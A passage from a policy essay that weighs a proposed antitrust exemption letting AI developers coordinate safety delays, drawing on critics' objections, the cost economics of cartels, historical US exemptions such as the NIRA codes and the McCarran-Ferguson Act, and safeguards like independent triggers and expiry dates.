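Less than four weeks after Amodei proposed a narrow waiver, the industry asked for a broad exemption. Anthropic may not have changed its mind, since other companies may have made the broader request, but the shift shows the pressure Congress would face.

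It is easier to define which risks a waiver covers than what developers may do about them. The Schiff-Banks bill lists its covered risks fairly precisely, and a judge could tell whether a model helps people build biological weapons. But if a waiver for "safety conversations" treats release dates as a safety matter, rivals can learn when they need not hurry. If it doesn't, developers can't plan a joint delay, which was the main reason for wanting a waiver. Most cartels also start with talk, so a waiver for talk alone could give too little help to a pause and still make it easier for rivals to avoid competing.

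An exemption for slowing AI development would also be hard to limit in time. A delay to repair a vulnerability ends when the repair is finished, but a limit on the general rate of progress has no such end, since someone can always argue that AI is moving too fast. One member of the Chamber's panel thought Congress was unlikely to produce a coherent exemption. Another feared that allowing explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would start "a slippery slope". Congress could probably write a narrow exemption for shared warnings, tests and short delays tied to a repair, while an exemption for pacing as such would be broad almost by definition.

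### Whom it would help

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. The Indian Express reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for AI. Some members of Congress also have doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

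Critics of large technology companies agree with these Republican officials on this point. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. Hanley has worked as a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He and Rao propose a way to structure safety talks rather than rejecting them altogether.

Regulation and an exemption would protect large companies in different ways. Suppose a law requires testing and outside evaluators, which cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 percent of it, while one with $250 million would pay 20 percent. The large company may support the rule because it hurts the small one more. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs and compares it to the economist Bruce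 Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed the legal shops. The newspaper sees Amodei as playing both parts.

An exemption that only let the leading developers slow down would often help smaller rivals such as Cohere, because they could keep working and catch up. Cohere would have reason to worry if the leaders could also write standards it had to meet, or persuade cloud companies not to serve it. Ferguson's complaint is therefore fair against an exemption combined with such powers, but weaker against one that comes with no new rules for outsiders.

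The leaders could still profit at their customers' expense. If a developer trains a $6 billion model every six months, it spends $12 billion a year. If all the leaders agree to train one every nine months instead, each spends $8 billion a year and has less to fear from the others. Each would save $4 billion a year whether or not it used the extra time for safety. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A safety advocate may read that as the solution to a race, an antitrust lawyer may read it as a description of a cartel, and both could be right.

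Business Today describes draft legislation by Anthropic that Politico obtained. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge first. Few new companies would come near that threshold, so the draft would do little to keep them out of the market. But it would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would be convenient for every large developer. In his November essay, Amodei says instead that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

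### What the companies' motives tell us

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower one. The company went public on November 19. Eleven days later, it announced the six-week delay to its next model, and its shares rose about 7 percent. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of the announcement's effect, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

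The best evidence of a company's sincerity is what it does against its own interests. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds the first of three steps, embedded evaluators, credible for this reason, because they cost Anthropic money, reduce its secrecy and may publish bad news about it. The article notes that the other two steps also bind Anthropic's competitors.

Even the first step has had problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports the commitment but says that developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, says it takes no money from AI companies, but it gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works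 at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. A competitor whose release depended on METR's verdict could reasonably object to these ties, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

Executives' motives are a limited guide to whether an exemption would serve safety. A sincere executive may leave, and the exemption would also cover his successor and every rival that joined. How companies used earlier exemptions is a more useful guide.

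### The record of earlier exemptions

The largest American experiment with antitrust exemptions began during the Great Depression, when the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write "codes of fair competition" that were exempt from antitrust law. In return, companies had to accept collective bargaining and minimum wages. The codes eventually covered more than 500 industries, and many codes set minimum prices or limited production.

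The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian estimated in "New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression" (2004) that these and related labour policies explain about 60 percent of the gap between output and its normal trend in the later 1930s. Economists dispute this. Gauti Eggertsson argued in "Was the New Deal Contractionary?" (2012) that higher prices helped the recovery because people had expected prices to keep falling. That defence would not help AI developers, who don't face an economy-wide collapse in prices.

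Before approving an industry code under the National Industrial Recovery Act, the President had to find that the trade association admitted members fairly and that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small businesses. The act was also set to expire after two years. Despite these safeguards, a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow concluded in 1934 that large companies dominated many of the codes. The Supreme Court struck the codes down in 1935, but Cole and Ohanian argue that much of the collusion continued because the government brought few antitrust cases for several years. Companies may therefore keep cooperating after an exemption ends.

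Congress passed the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 to help small exporters face foreign cartels. It let exporters act together abroad as long as they did not restrain trade at home. An FTC review in 1967 found that small companies made little use of the Act, and that the export groups formed under it accounted for only about 2 percent of American exports by then. Some members went beyond the exemption. In 1949 a federal court found that an association of alkali producers had illegally divided world markets with foreign companies under agreements that went back to the 1920s, though the association had been registered with the FTC all that time.

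The insurance exemption has also helped small companies. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, antitrust law mostly does not apply to the business of insurance where states regulate it. Insurers have used this freedom to pool data on past claims, which is most useful to small companies because they have too few claims of their own to estimate risks well. If AI developers shared incident reports, smaller rivals might benefit in the same way.

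The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused insurers of getting reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) to refuse business in order to force other insurers to offer narrower policies. The Supreme Court let some of the claims proceed as boycott claims. Developers who asked a cloud company to turn away a rival would be doing something similar, but the Schiff-Banks bill's provision on delays has no exception for boycotts.

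Congress ended most of the antitrust exemption for health insurance in January 2021, after more than 75 years. In 2009, the Congressional Budget Office had expected that ending it would change premiums very little. An exemption can evidently last for decades without doing much good or harm.

The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created to review antitrust law, concluded in its 2007 report that exemptions usually benefit small, concentrated groups while consumers bear the cost, and that Congress should grant them rarely. The commission said that anyone who wants an exemption should have to show that the conduct would otherwise be illegal and that it serves a social goal more important than competition. If Congress does grant one, the commission favoured an expiry date, a report from the FTC before any renewal, and limited protection, such as limiting liability to actual damages.

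None of these exemptions was meant to prevent a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence about whether exempting AI developers would make anything safer. They are better evidence about the harm that can come from relying on good intentions. A pause on an AI model that can break into hospital computer systems could meet the commission's test, but a general limit on the pace of progress would have much more difficulty meeting it.

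### Safeguards that would answer the critics

The most important safeguard is a trigger that the developers don't control, because it distinguishes a delay for safety from one that suits the companies. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said a credible pause must "specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A failed test could start the delay and a finished repair could end it. The developers should not choose who runs the test. Anthropic's draft legislation would let them pay evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator might still be lenient to keep a developer as a client. A public body could instead collect the fees and assign the evaluators.

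Public notice would let customers, rivals and journalists look for abuse of the exemption. Announcing the exact weakness would help criminals, so the developers could immediately publish their names, the dates and the general danger, then publish the technical details after the weakness is fixed. Even the general announcement would reveal that the dangerous ability exists, which would do some harm, but probably little once several companies know.

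Each delay and the law itself both need an expiry date. A delay might end after 60 days unless a new test justified more time, and the law might end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The experience of the 1930s suggests that enforcers should also watch the companies closely just after an exemption ends.

Open membership would answer part of Gomez's objection. Any developer that can keep the information secure should be able to receive warnings, use the shared tests and help write the standards. A pause raises other concerns, because customers have nowhere else to go if every developer joins, and joining is hardly voluntary if members can punish outsiders. The law should therefore forbid members from asking suppliers or customers to boycott a developer that refuses to pause. The government would then have to deal with any dangerous model outside the group.

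Government supervision requires more than receiving a notice. An official could attend the meetings, keep a record and stop any discussion of prices or unrelated products. The National Industrial Recovery Act shows that formal approval is not enough when the industry writes the rules and the government lacks the staff or the will to question them. A further problem with AI is that a few companies employ many of the people who understand it. The supervisors might also oppose any exemption. Ferguson and Sacks both distrust the companies' request, so an exemption that required their consent might never be used. A judge could review any delay longer than 60 days, using the evaluator's evidence, so that the final decision would not rest with an official, whether friendly or hostile.
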